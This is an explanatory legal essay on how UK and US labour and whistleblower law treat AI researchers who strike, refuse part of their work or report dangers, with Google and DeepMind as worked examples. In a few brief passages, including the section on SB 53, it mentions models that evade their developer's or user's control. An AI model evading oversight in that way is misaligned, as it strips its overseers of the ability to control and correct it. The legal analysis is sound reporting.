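Action short of a strike can cost workers more pay than they expect. In *Miles v Wakefield* (1987), a registrar refused to conduct weddings on Saturday mornings, though he was willing to do other work then. His council withheld pay for those three hours of his 37-hour week, and the House of Lords ruled that it could. That deduction was proportionate, but an employer may instead refuse to accept partial work at all.

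Employees who refuse even a small part of their work can lose all their pay. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council housing officer joined a union boycott of enquiries from councillors but did the rest of his job for about five weeks. Clearing the backlog afterwards took him around three hours. The council had warned staff in advance that it would not pay them unless they did all their work, and that anything else they did would be voluntary. The Court of Appeal held that it owed him nothing for the whole period.

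Suppose the researcher on £146,000 joins a four-week research strike. She refuses to work on improving Gemini, which normally takes 30% of her time, but continues her safety research and other duties. Her normal pay for the 28 days is £11,200. If Google accepts the rest of her work and deducts pay in proportion, she loses £3,360. If Google tells her beforehand that it will not accept partial work, she could lose the whole £11,200 even if she does the other 70% of her job.

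To do this, Google would have to make its position clear and keep to it. It couldn't tell her that her other work was voluntary and then assign her new tasks as usual. It might also hesitate to offend researchers whom competitors would like to hire. But the threat alone could deter many people from taking part.

It is uncertain whether the new protection against detriments limits such deductions. British universities have withheld, or threatened to withhold, all pay from lecturers who refused to mark students' work, although marking is a small part of their job. Katsaroumpas argues that deductions this large are often meant to punish or deter, and that the government should have said expressly that only proportionate ones are exempt from section 236A. The regulations leave the common law rules on pay deductions unchanged.

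Employers will say that *Wiluszynski* is one of those rules. Ashwood and Rosney, who advise employers, refer more cautiously to "proportionate" deductions, and the Department for Business and Trade recorded unions' complaints about large deductions but did not resolve the issue. Until a court does, researchers risk losing all their pay. A CWU strike fund would have to allow for that even if members refused only a few hours of work a week.

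A research strike attracts people worried about safety partly because testing and monitoring would continue. If Google refused to accept partial work and stopped paying staff for testing and monitoring, some would stop doing that work. The union could try to agree with Google in advance that named safety staff would stay at work on full pay. This would reduce the union's leverage somewhat but make the strike easier to defend in public.

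Deliberately working slowly or unhelpfully can also breach an employment contract. In *Ticehurst v British Telecommunications* (1992), a manager took part in a campaign to withdraw "goodwill" and refused to sign a promise to work normally, so the company sent her home without pay. The Court of Appeal ruled for the company, holding that a manager breaks her contract if she uses her discretion to disrupt the business, even if each decision would be acceptable if made for another reason. A senior researcher who deliberately chose unpromising experiments to delay Gemini would be in the same position.

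### Organising a research strike

The CWU would need to define carefully what its members should refuse. The organisers' description, work expected to significantly improve core products, leaves a lot to each person's judgement. Fixing a fault that makes Gemini give dangerous medical advice, for example, also improves the product. A researcher who refuses a task that the union hasn't asked her to refuse may lose her protection, because section 238A covers only action that the union has lawfully called. A list of projects and types of task would be safer than a general principle.

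Researchers who jointly stop working on Gemini without a union call take a risk, even if their contracts let them choose their own projects. In *Faust* (1983), workers at a packing company refused voluntary overtime to put pressure on their employer over pay, and it dismissed them. The Court of Appeal held that they had taken industrial action even though their contracts did not oblige them to work the overtime. If a group of researchers agrees to stop proposing improvements to Gemini until Google meets a demand, a tribunal could treat that as industrial action too.

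The union would also have to limit its call to staff employed in Britain, because a ballot in London does not protect colleagues in California or Zurich.

British rules generally stop employment agencies from supplying temporary staff to cover for strikers, but Google could reassign the strikers' work to other employees, including those abroad, or give some of it to AI agents. A research strike would therefore put most pressure on the company if the strikers knew things about a system that others could not quickly learn.

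### Unofficial action

Researchers who take industrial action without their union's backing risk losing the right to claim unfair dismissal. Under section 237 of TULRCA, an employee dismissed while taking part in unofficial industrial action generally has no such claim, however long she has worked there. Exceptions apply if she was dismissed for certain reasons, such as whistleblowing.

Suppose 60 DeepMind researchers agree in a group chat on Sunday to stop work on a military project the next day, and ten of them are CWU members. If the union has not authorised the action, it is unofficial for all 60. Google could dismiss any of them while the refusal continued, and could single out the organisers.

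If none of the people taking part belongs to a union, their action is not unofficial in law. Broadly, section 238 then allows a tribunal to consider the dismissals if the employer dismissed only some of those taking part, or took some back within three months and not others, which discourages the employer from picking out individuals. This would rarely help at DeepMind, because a single union member in the group is enough to make the action unofficial.

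Researchers can also lose protection by belonging to a different union from the one that called the strike. If the CWU calls a lawful strike, a colleague who belongs to no union can join it with the same protection as a CWU member. But section 237 treats a strike as unofficial for a union member unless that person's own union has authorised or endorsed it. Someone who joined Prospect through its new access to Google's offices and then took part in a CWU strike could therefore be dismissed with no claim for unfair dismissal, unless Prospect also backed the strike. The same applies to Unite's members if only the CWU has a valid ballot.

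If a local CWU representative at DeepMind called for an immediate stoppage, the union would normally be legally responsible and could be sued, unless it quickly disowned the call in writing. If it did disown the call, it would have to warn its members that anyone dismissed while taking unofficial action could not claim unfair dismissal. The stoppage would become unofficial at the end of the next working day, so members would need to return to work by then.

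If a few researchers were dismissed for stopping work on impulse, their union could not lawfully call a strike to get them reinstated. Section 223 removes the union's immunity if one of its reasons for calling action is that an employer dismissed people for unofficial action.

The month of ballots and notices before a strike may be hardest on safety researchers who believe that a model is about to cause harm. Whistleblowing and health and safety law may help them, but neither was written as a substitute for a strike.

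### Strikes that endanger life

In extreme cases, people on a properly balloted strike could still commit an offence under section 240 of TULRCA, which makes it a crime to maliciously break an employment contract when this will probably endanger life or valuable property. The offence dates from 1875, and the maximum penalty is three months in prison and a small fine. A ballot is no defence to the charge, because the union's immunity covers only civil claims, but it would help to show that strikers were not acting maliciously.

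There appear to be no reported prosecutions under the section. The section would be hard to apply to testers who refused to approve a release, because if the company released the model anyway, its own decision would be the more obvious cause of any harm.

The risk is greater for people who keep a deployed system safe from hour to hour. Suppose a hospital relies on a model to prioritise emergency patients, and the engineers on call know it has started giving wrong answers. If they all left without telling anyone, they could have reason to believe that patients would probably be hurt. The same might be true of a security team that walked out during an attempt to steal a model's weights, if the theft would put lives at risk.

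Health unions agree which emergency services their members will keep running during a strike. The CWU could do the same for incident response, security and monitoring for dangerous misuse. It could offer Google a list of exempt roles when it gives notice of a strike.

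## When may researchers in the US strike or refuse part of their work?

Researchers in the United States can strike without a union, a ballot or advance notice if they stop all their work and are striking over their own working conditions. If they refuse only some tasks and draw pay for the rest, the NLRA does not protect them and the laboratory can dismiss them. In Britain, a spontaneous walkout carries more risk than a partial refusal, which a union can lawfully call after a ballot.

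### The machinists who went home

On 5 January 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11°F (about −12°C). The furnace that heated Washington Aluminum's machine shop had broken down overnight. The eight machinists on the day shift had no union. Their foreman said that if they had any guts they would go home, and seven of them left. One later testified that they hoped leaving would get some heat into the plant. By nine o'clock, the company's president had ordered their dismissal.

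In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for the machinists. A lower court had held that they should first have made a demand and given the company a chance to meet it. The Supreme Court disagreed because several of them had already complained about the cold and they had no union to negotiate for them. The company could not rely on its rule against leaving without permission, because that rule would have prohibited almost any walkout. The company was already repairing the furnace, but that did not matter because legal protection does not depend on whether a walkout was wise.

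Suppose a Californian laboratory tells 12 testers on Friday to work all weekend so that it can release a model on Monday. If they agree that the hours are unreasonable and go home together, their legal position is much the same as the machinists'. A British union would need at least a month to organise the same protest lawfully. American law requires advance notice mainly from unions at health care institutions and unions whose contract is ending. The testers would have a weaker case if they left only because the model might harm the public, since a strike, like a letter, must be for employees' "mutual aid or protection".

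### Refusing some of the work

The NLRB describes a partial strike as one in which employees refuse part of their assigned duties or refuse to work the full day (quoted in Landry 2016, a law review note). The leading case is *Elk Lumber* (1950). A lumber company had moved the men who loaded its railway cars from piece rates to an hourly wage that paid them much less, and they responded by loading fewer cars. The Board upheld their dismissal because they had tried to keep working on terms they had set themselves.

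In *Audubon Health Care* (1983), nursing-home aides refused to cover a short-staffed section but kept looking after the residents in their own. The Board held that this was also a partial strike. The aides had an ordinary workplace grievance, so the case shows that a good reason does not protect workers who refuse part of their work while carrying on with the rest.

The case closest to AI research is *Yale University* (1999). Teaching assistants who wanted Yale to recognise their union withheld undergraduates' marks at the end of the autumn 1995 term. According to The Harvard Crimson, Yale threatened to expel them, deny them teaching work and put negative letters of recommendation in their files. A judge found that the grade strike was a partial strike, and the Board agreed. Researchers on a research strike would also withhold the part of their work that their employer most wanted at that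 moment.

Courts can be stricter than the Board. The Board found that rehabilitation staff who had protested against a pay cut were not on a partial strike, but in *Vencare Ancillary Serv., Inc. v. NLRB* (2003), a federal appeals court refused to enforce its order.

Protest at work is treated differently if the employees still do all their work. CalChamber's *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike* describes a 2020 case in which the Board held that telephone company staff in Ohio had not gone on a partial strike by coming to work in street clothes to protest a shortage of uniforms. Researchers could similarly wear a badge demanding a right to refuse projects while continuing to train Gemini.

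A partial strike is unprotected but usually not illegal. The Supreme Court held in *Insurance Agents* (1960) that a union does not break its duty to bargain merely by organising one during negotiations, and in 1976 it stopped Wisconsin from banning a union's joint refusal of overtime. A laboratory could therefore dismiss people for joining a research strike, but it would generally have no grounds for a court order to stop the strike. If it clearly forgave the strikers and let them return to normal work, the Board might stop it from punishing them later for the same refusal.

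### Overtime and the GE Appliances case

The Board treats overtime more leniently. Under *Polytech* (1972), it presumes that a single joint refusal to work overtime is a protected strike, unless there is evidence that the refusal is part of a plan or pattern of stoppages. The testers in the weekend example could rely on this presumption, but they would lose it if they refused every weekend and worked normally in between.

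In May 2026 the Board decided a case about overtime that did not affect *Polytech*. About 15 minutes before the end of a shift in November 2023, LaDonna Dawson, a probationary worker on a dishwasher assembly line in Kentucky, learned that she would have to stay late. She argued with her manager and asked whether any regulation set how much notice the company had to give. The company dismissed her the next day, accusing her of yelling and disrupting work.

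The NLRB's *GE Appliances, a Haier Company* (2026) upheld Dawson's dismissal. Bloomberg Law's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026) described her conduct as resistance to overtime, but the legal question was whether she had acted to enforce her union's contract with the company. The judge found no evidence that she had referred to the contract's overtime terms. The judge also found that she had no reasonable basis for thinking the company was breaking them, because she had received a written overtime notice and several colleagues had explained the policy to her. Dawson represented herself before the Board, and the general counsel did not appeal, so the decision adds little to the law on joint refusals.

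The judge's test comes from *City Disposal* (1984), in which a driver refused to take out a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract said that drivers need not use unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that one employee who honestly and reasonably invokes a union contract is acting in concert with the colleagues who negotiated it. If an American laboratory ever agreed to a moral refusal clause, an engineer could therefore rely on it to decline a project alone, and she might keep her protection even if she had misread it. The laboratory could limit this by negotiating a rule that staff must do disputed work first and complain afterwards.

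### Repeated short strikes

The Board also generally refuses to protect repeated one-day stoppages of all work if they are part of a plan, so researchers usually can't use them to avoid the partial strike rule.

The NLRB's *Walmart Stores, Inc* (2019) concerned OUR Walmart, a group of shop workers that a food workers' union had helped to form. The group organised four sets of strikes between October 2012 and November 2013. In the third, between 100 and 130 people stopped work for five or six days and travelled to the company's shareholder meeting in Arkansas. Walmart disciplined or dismissed 54 of them for missing shifts.

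The Board held, by two votes to one, that the company had acted lawfully because the strike was part of a plan to strike, return to work and strike again for the same goals. The union had formally agreed during the case that it intended to continue striking in the same way. At least 29 of the strikers had never struck before, but the majority held that they lost protection by joining the plan.

Lauren McFerran, the dissenting member, pointed out that this strike was about six months apart from the ones before and after it, that no store had closed, and that the strikers had given up their pay and risked being replaced. In her view, the Board had previously withheld protection only when strikers meant to throw a company into confusion or tried to strike and work at the same time. Labor Notes' *Walmart NLRB Decision Doesn’t Change Intermittent Strike Rules*, written for union activists, attributes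 the result to the union's damaging admission.

Under either reading, researchers risk losing protection if they announce a series of strikes in advance. A laboratory's staff could safely strike twice if each strike had its own cause, such as the dismissal of a colleague in March and a cut in testing staff in April. The Board protected three strikes within two weeks in an earlier case for this reason. But a promise to walk out on the day of every model release would be direct evidence of a plan to strike repeatedly, and a refusal to work on Fridays would resemble a weekend strike by Honolulu bus workers that the Board held unprotected in 1954.

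### Is the rule fair?

The main argument for these rules is that both sides should lose something in a strike. The employer loses the work, and the strikers lose their pay and risk being replaced. In the *Walmart* case, the majority reasoned that people who plan to return within days and then strike again avoid the risk of being replaced. The argument is stronger against a partial strike, because the employee may not even lose pay. Without the rule, an engineer could keep a full salary for months while refusing to work on the project her employer most needed.

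Critics reply that Congress never made this distinction. *Partial Strikes and National Labor Policy*, a Michigan Law Review article, relies on the labour statute's definition of a strike, which includes "any concerted slowdown". Section 13 of the NLRA provides that nothing in the Act shall diminish the right to strike unless the Act specifically does so. But the definition does not protect every kind of strike, and section 13 also preserves existing limits on the right. Landry objects on more practical grounds that workers cannot easily tell in advance when they will lose protection, because the Board and the courts decide case by case.

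Block (2019), a Harvard labour law specialist, argues that the rule on repeated strikes denies the right to strike to low-paid workers without a union, who cannot afford a long stoppage and often belong to ethnic minorities. Her argument does little to help AI researchers, because they are among the best-paid employees in the country and she accepts that a traditional strike suits people who have savings and are difficult to replace.

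A better objection for researchers is that the rule rewards the more disruptive choice. A company can dismiss a researcher who refuses to make a model more capable but keeps testing it for dangerous behaviour. If she stops both tasks, it cannot dismiss her for striking. This encourages researchers who care about safety to stop their safety work too. Employers could instead protect themselves from partial refusals by deducting pay or sending people home, as British employers do.

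Reform of the rules on partial and repeated strikes seems unlikely. In 2016 the Board's general counsel made the most far-reaching recent proposal, which was to protect repeated strikes over a single dispute. According to LexBlog (2016), even that proposal required strikers to stop work completely, so it would not have covered a research strike. In August 2026 the present general counsel listed 13 areas of precedent that she wants the Board to reconsider, and these rules are not among them (Jackson Lewis, 2026).

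### The "air gap" refusal at Google

In early 2018, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military work, including a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) relied on four current and former employees, who said colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine".

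The refusal worked, at least for a while. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's most senior technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, and another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. The sources also credited the engineers with inspiring the larger protests that led Google to give up Project Maven.

If Google had dismissed the engineers, they would probably have had no claim under the NLRA. They were refusing one assignment while doing other work for full pay, which is a partial strike. They were also objecting to their employer's customers rather than to their own working conditions. The Act might have excluded any engineers who had authority over colleagues. Their best argument that this was not a partial strike would have been that Google let engineers choose their projects, so they had turned down an invitation rather than an order. That argument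 would have depended on how much choice Google really gave them.

Their success therefore owed more to their standing in the company than to the law. Bloomberg noted that the feature was not very hard to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. Google remained interested in such work, and by April 2026 it was negotiating to supply AI for air-gapped classified military networks. Staff who objected argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models there, according to The Next Web. Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees' leverage now appeared limited.

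If the nine had instead asked Google for a right to decline military projects and stopped all work when it refused, their strike would have been lawful in form. They could have argued that the dispute was about their own duties, and they would have had a reasonable case. But they would have lost their pay, and Google could have hired replacements.

### A research strike in California

A research strike is almost by definition a partial strike, because the staff carry on with their other work. If 60 non-supervisory researchers in California began one to obtain a moral refusal clause, Google could dismiss them all, because the law would protect their demand but not a partial strike in support of it. In London, 60 researchers who took the same action for the same demand after a valid union ballot would have protection against dismissal, although they might lose all their pay.

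The Californians could protect themselves better by stopping all work, including their other research, code reviews, meetings and replies to work messages. People who work from home would need to be especially careful, because someone who ignores requests about Gemini but answers those about her other project is back on a partial strike. Staff at the office should leave it, because the NLRB's *The Right to Strike* lists the sit-down strike, in which employees stay in the workplace and refuse to work, among the kinds the law does not protect.

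About 20,000 Google employees around the world walked out for part of a day in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. US law clearly protects a single walkout of that kind over working conditions. The strikers could return whenever they chose, as long as they had no plan to repeat the strike.

A complete stoppage would also halt the researchers' safety work. Keeping a few researchers on duty with full pay to avoid this would carry some risk, because the company might present the strike as a selective refusal of duties. The safest arrangement would be a written agreement with the company before the strike, naming the people who would continue all their normal work while the others did none.

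The company can stop paying strikers' salaries. Their share grants might also stop vesting, depending on the terms of the share plan and how the company treats other unpaid absences. For many AI researchers, this could matter more than the lost salary.

### Permanent replacement

In *Mackay Radio* (1938), telegraph operators in San Francisco went on strike, and the company brought in staff from other cities. The strike soon failed. Some of the replacements wanted to stay, and the company refused to take back five strikers who had been prominent in the union. The Supreme Court held that the company could not refuse to take them back because of their union activity. But the Court also remarked that an employer need not dismiss replacements to make room for returning strikers, and this became the rule.

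Waiting a year for a vacancy could harm a researcher as much as dismissal if their field changes every few months. The company would have difficulty finding replacements, particularly for people who know how a large model was trained.

The rule applies to economic strikers, who strike for something such as better conditions. It does not apply to people who strike in protest at an employer's violation of the NLRA, who can have their jobs back afterwards even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. If a laboratory unlawfully dismissed two people for signing a protected letter and 60 colleagues walked out over it, those colleagues would be much more secure than if they had struck for a moral refusal clause. They would still be taking a risk, because the Board would decide only later whether the dismissals were unlawful.

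A laboratory could also, almost certainly, use AI agents to do the strikers' work during the strike. If it then said their jobs no longer existed, the strikers could cite *Capehorn Industry* (2001), which the NLRB's *Boeing complaint* summarises. In that case, the Board ruled against an employer that had permanently subcontracted strikers' work without a legitimate business reason and refused to take them back. The Board does not seem to have ruled on replacing strikers with software, and a laboratory that had planned the automation before the strike would have a good defence.

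### Promises not to strike

Most American union contracts contain a promise not to strike while the contract lasts, usually in exchange for having an arbitrator settle grievances. Employees who break that promise can lose their jobs, unless they are protesting certain serious violations of the NLRA by their employer.

This hardly affects AI researchers at present, since white-collar staff in Silicon Valley have largely stayed out of unions, as KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes. A laboratory also could not get the same result by putting a promise never to strike in each employee's contract, because the NLRB would almost certainly treat that as unlawful interference with employees' rights.

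A laboratory that agreed to a union contract letting researchers refuse work on moral grounds would almost certainly ask for a no-strike promise in return. Researchers could then refuse individual projects and have an arbitrator enforce that right, but they could not strike over a military deal signed the following year unless the union had negotiated an exception.

### Strikes against a customer

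Even a complete walkout is unprotected if its purpose lies outside the Act. Labor Relations Update (2019), a blog by management lawyers, says a strike for a higher minimum wage is protected but a strike over where the employer sells its goods is not. A one-day strike by Google staff with the sole demand "cancel the Pentagon contract" would therefore be unprotected, and Google could dismiss everyone who took part.

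A union that called that strike might also violate section 8(b)(4) of the NLRA, which bans secondary boycotts. The union may ask the company to drop the customer, and the company may agree, but the union may not strike to force the company to do so.

*Allied International* (1982), the case of the dockworkers who refused Soviet cargo, is the hardest precedent for researchers with moral objections. Allied, an American importer of Soviet wood products, sued the dockworkers' union for its losses. The union argued that it wanted only to free its members from a "morally repugnant duty", not to stop anyone's trade. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, reasoning that many secondary boycotts have this aim and that a union also intends the heavy losses it can foresee for neutral businesses.

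Google's lawyers could use that answer against a strike for a moral refusal clause. The researchers could reply that the shipping firms in the *Allied* case were bystanders to a quarrel with the Soviet Union, whereas Google itself would be ordering its staff to do the work they objected to. They could also reply that the clause would let Google give the work to willing colleagues, so the Pentagon would not have to lose its supplier, whereas the dockworkers' boycott had stopped Allied's imports. Both replies seem strong, but no court appears to have considered them in a case about software.

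The union would have to separate its demands even more carefully than in Britain. British courts ask whether a dispute is "wholly or mainly" about employment, so a strike with a minor political aim can still be protected. Under section 8(b)(4), a single unlawful object is enough to make a strike unlawful. If an American union struck for both a moral refusal clause and an end to sales to Israel, the second demand could make the whole strike unlawful.

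Participants in an unlawful strike can lose their jobs, and businesses that suffer losses can sue the union for damages. The laboratory would struggle to get a federal court order to end the strike. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals* (1982), which arose from the same boycott of Soviet trade, the Supreme Court held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act restricts such orders even when a strike is political. However, the NLRB can ask a court to stop a secondary boycott, and it must give such cases priority.

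Section 8(b)(4) applies to labour organisations and their agents. A few researchers who walked out together without an organisation that deals with management over working conditions might fall outside it. They would still have no protection against dismissal, because their purpose would be the same.

### Walking out of safety-critical work

*Glacier Northwest* (2023) shows how far strikers' duty to take reasonable precautions goes. Drivers for a concrete company in Washington State went on strike on a morning when many of their trucks were already full, and at least 16 of them brought loaded trucks back to the yard. Concrete can ruin a truck if it hardens inside, so the company had to unload it quickly and throw it away. The company saved the trucks, then sued the union in state court.

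The union argued that the NLRA blocked the lawsuit because the strike was at least arguably protected. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one, because the drivers had reported for work and let the company prepare concrete that they were about to abandon. The Court accepted that strikes often cost employers money, and that workers do not lose protection merely because perishable goods spoil.

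Researchers who stopped work halfway through a training run would therefore not lose protection just because expensive chips stood idle. They should first save the model's state so that others could resume the run. They would be much more likely to lose protection if they started a costly run knowing they were about to leave it to fail, since that is close to what the drivers did. Data centre engineers who walked away from a failing cooling system would probably also lose protection.

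Safety staff who stop testing an unreleased model put nothing in imminent danger, because the company can delay the release. Staff who monitor a deployed model for attacks, or who guard its weights, are in a position more like the drivers'. Before they stop work, they should tell the company, hand over access and open incidents, and allow enough time for someone to take over. An hour might be enough if trained colleagues are available.

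The rule on precautions mainly concerns the employer's property. A handover also protects the public, and it would take away the laboratory's best argument for punishing the strikers or suing their union.

### Abnormally dangerous conditions

Under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" are not on strike, so a no-strike promise does not bind them. The NLRB gives the example of employees who walked out of a spray-painting shop because its ventilation had failed. The provision may not cover researchers who fear what they are building, because it refers to dangerous conditions at the workplace.

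Workers need evidence of danger to rely on section 502. In *Gateway Coal* (1974), foremen at a Pennsylvania mine had falsified records of the air flow, which miners depend on to prevent explosions. The company suspended them, then let two return to work, and the miners refused to work under them. An arbitrator decided that the two foremen could safely do their jobs. The Supreme Court held that the miners' contract obliged them to accept arbitration and not to strike over the dispute. It also held that an honest fear was not enough for section 502 and that the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of abnormal danger.

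AI researchers could perhaps meet that standard of evidence, for example if a laboratory's own tests showed that a model helps people make biological weapons or tries to evade its controls. But the section covers conditions in the place where employees work, and a model that could help a stranger make a weapon does not make the office where they test it dangerous.

Applying the section to a model capable of causing a catastrophe would stretch its wording a long way. Such a model endangers the people who built it, but it endangers their neighbours equally, and the builders would still be in danger if they stopped work, so the danger is hard to describe as a condition of their workplace. Congress wrote the section after decades of mining and factory accidents, and courts have been reluctant to extend it. In 1999 the Board applied it to workers at a Tennessee plant that made depleted uranium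 munitions, because of their own exposure to radioactive dust. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2002.

The section could still help technicians in a data centre with faulty electrical systems, or staff who handle dangerous pathogens to check a model's biological advice if their laboratory's containment equipment failed. Employees not bound by a no-strike promise seldom need it, because *Washington Aluminum* already protects a joint walkout over unsafe conditions, whether or not the danger is abnormal.

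## What protects a researcher who refuses or reports without a union?

Whistleblowing laws in both countries protect a researcher who reports a danger through the right channels, even if she acts alone. Far fewer laws protect her if she refuses the work. New York's law on refusal is the most generous of the American ones discussed here, because it requires only a reasonable belief that the work is unlawful or specifically endangers the public. In California the work must actually break the law, and in Britain the danger must be serious and imminent. Most of these rights cover directors and managers whom the NLRA leaves out. A group can usually use them too, but each member must qualify separately.

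### Reporting a danger under SB 53

California's *SB 53*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids these "frontier developers" from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers or breaches of the Act. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests whether models can help make weapons would qualify, as would a security engineer who guards model weights. An engineer who trains a model to write better code probably would not, although she might be the first to notice it evading its controls. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to the bill that narrowed who is eligible.

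The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act's rules on transparency and safety, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

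- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encouraged dozens of unconnected users to harm themselves over a year would not meet this definition of catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A tester in California who fears that the Pentagon will lawfully use Gemini to choose targets therefore cannot rely on the danger provision.

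SB 53 protects a covered researcher who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or the public. The law would not protect 20 testers for publishing an open letter about a dangerous model, but it would protect all of them for sending the same text to their director and the attorney general. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

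If the company punishes the researcher, she has to prove only that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, a higher standard than an employer faces before the NLRB. It is too early to know how many people have used these rights, since the attorney general's annual reports on them begin in 2027.

SB 53 does not mention refusing work. If a tester reports that a model is dangerous and then declines to prepare it for release, SB 53 protects her report but not her refusal.

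### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees at every company, including senior managers. Subdivision (b) protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of a state or federal law or regulation. She may tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for staff who are not covered employees, so the engineer who improves a model's coding could report that her company had broken SB 53. But section 1102.5 does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

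A group can use the section together, even if management already knows the facts. In *Kolla's* (2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub owner that he had not paid her for several shifts. The California Supreme Court held that her complaint was protected even though the owner may well have known about the unpaid wages. If 30 researchers tell a director that the company skipped a legally required report, the company cannot dismiss the last 29 on the ground that they disclosed nothing new.

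Subdivision (c) protects refusing to take part in an activity only if the activity would result in a breach of the law. A California appeals court held in *Nejadian* (2019) that a reasonable but mistaken belief is not enough. An engineer who refuses an order therefore risks a court later disagreeing with her reading of the law, while reporting the same order would be less risky.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is relying on subdivision (b). According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, Kim joined in 2024 and soon moved into a leadership position. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, rejected his attempts to add safety mechanisms to the chatbot Grok and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint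 Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in June, lists retaliation under section 1102.5 as its first claim. There seems to be no ruling yet.

Kim will have to identify the law he thought xAI was breaking, which may be difficult. He argues in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The company could reply that a warning about future breaches does not disclose a violation. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dismissed him. Under that law, someone responsible for safety who gave the same warning today could rely on the danger itself, without showing that the company had broken any law.

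Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code also stop employers from controlling their employees' political activities. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read these sections broadly, holding that campaigning for gay rights counted as political activity. The Californian signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who asked the US government to act, would probably have a good claim if their employer punished them for signing, whatever the NLRB decided about the letter. The sections do not give employees a right to refuse an assignment.

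### New York's laws

New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers in much the same way as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, largely to match California's wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists protection for employees who report safety concerns but gives no details. The Act probably adds little to the protection New York employees already have.

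Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which the legislature broadened from January 2022, is the main protection for researchers there. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors. Employees used to have to show that their employer had actually broken the law in a way that endangered the public. They now need only "reasonably believe" that it has broken the law or that its activity poses a substantial and specific danger, according to CNYBJ, a business newspaper in upstate New York. The section protects people who report such activity, object to it or refuse to take part in it.

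A researcher in Google's New York office could therefore refuse to help release a model that her tests showed could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, even if the release was lawful. Her colleague in California could not rely on section 1102.5 for the same refusal. If ten people on her team refused with her, each of them could bring a claim. But the danger has to be specific, so a general fear of superintelligence would probably not be enough. It is also unclear whether a court would treat the US military's lawful use of a model as a danger to public health or safety.

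A court recently applied section 740 to product safety. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York allowed a claim to proceed from an engineering executive at Chartwell Pharmaceuticals, who said the company had dismissed him for reporting unsafe manufacturing. He alleged that someone there had told him to "mind his own business" (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether his account is true.

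### The federal bill

No US federal statute specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support, and U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records its referral to a Senate committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. In early August, the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covered intimate images, including deepfakes.

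The bill would protect current and former employees who report breaches of the law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. This would help engineers outside California and New York, and those with national security concerns. The bill covers reporting and does not appear to protect anyone who refuses to work.

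Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out that it could leave out evaluators whom laboratories hire to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The omission of state law matters more while Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, because many of the duties a laboratory might breach are in California's SB 53.

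### Danger to the workers themselves

Federal workplace safety law contains a right to refuse, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's factory in Marion, Ohio, a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor caught objects that fell from conveyors, and maintenance staff sometimes had to stand on it. In June 1974 a worker fell through it and died. Two colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to managers, and Deemer contacted the federal safety agency. The next day their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen. They refused, and he sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours. Both later received written reprimands.

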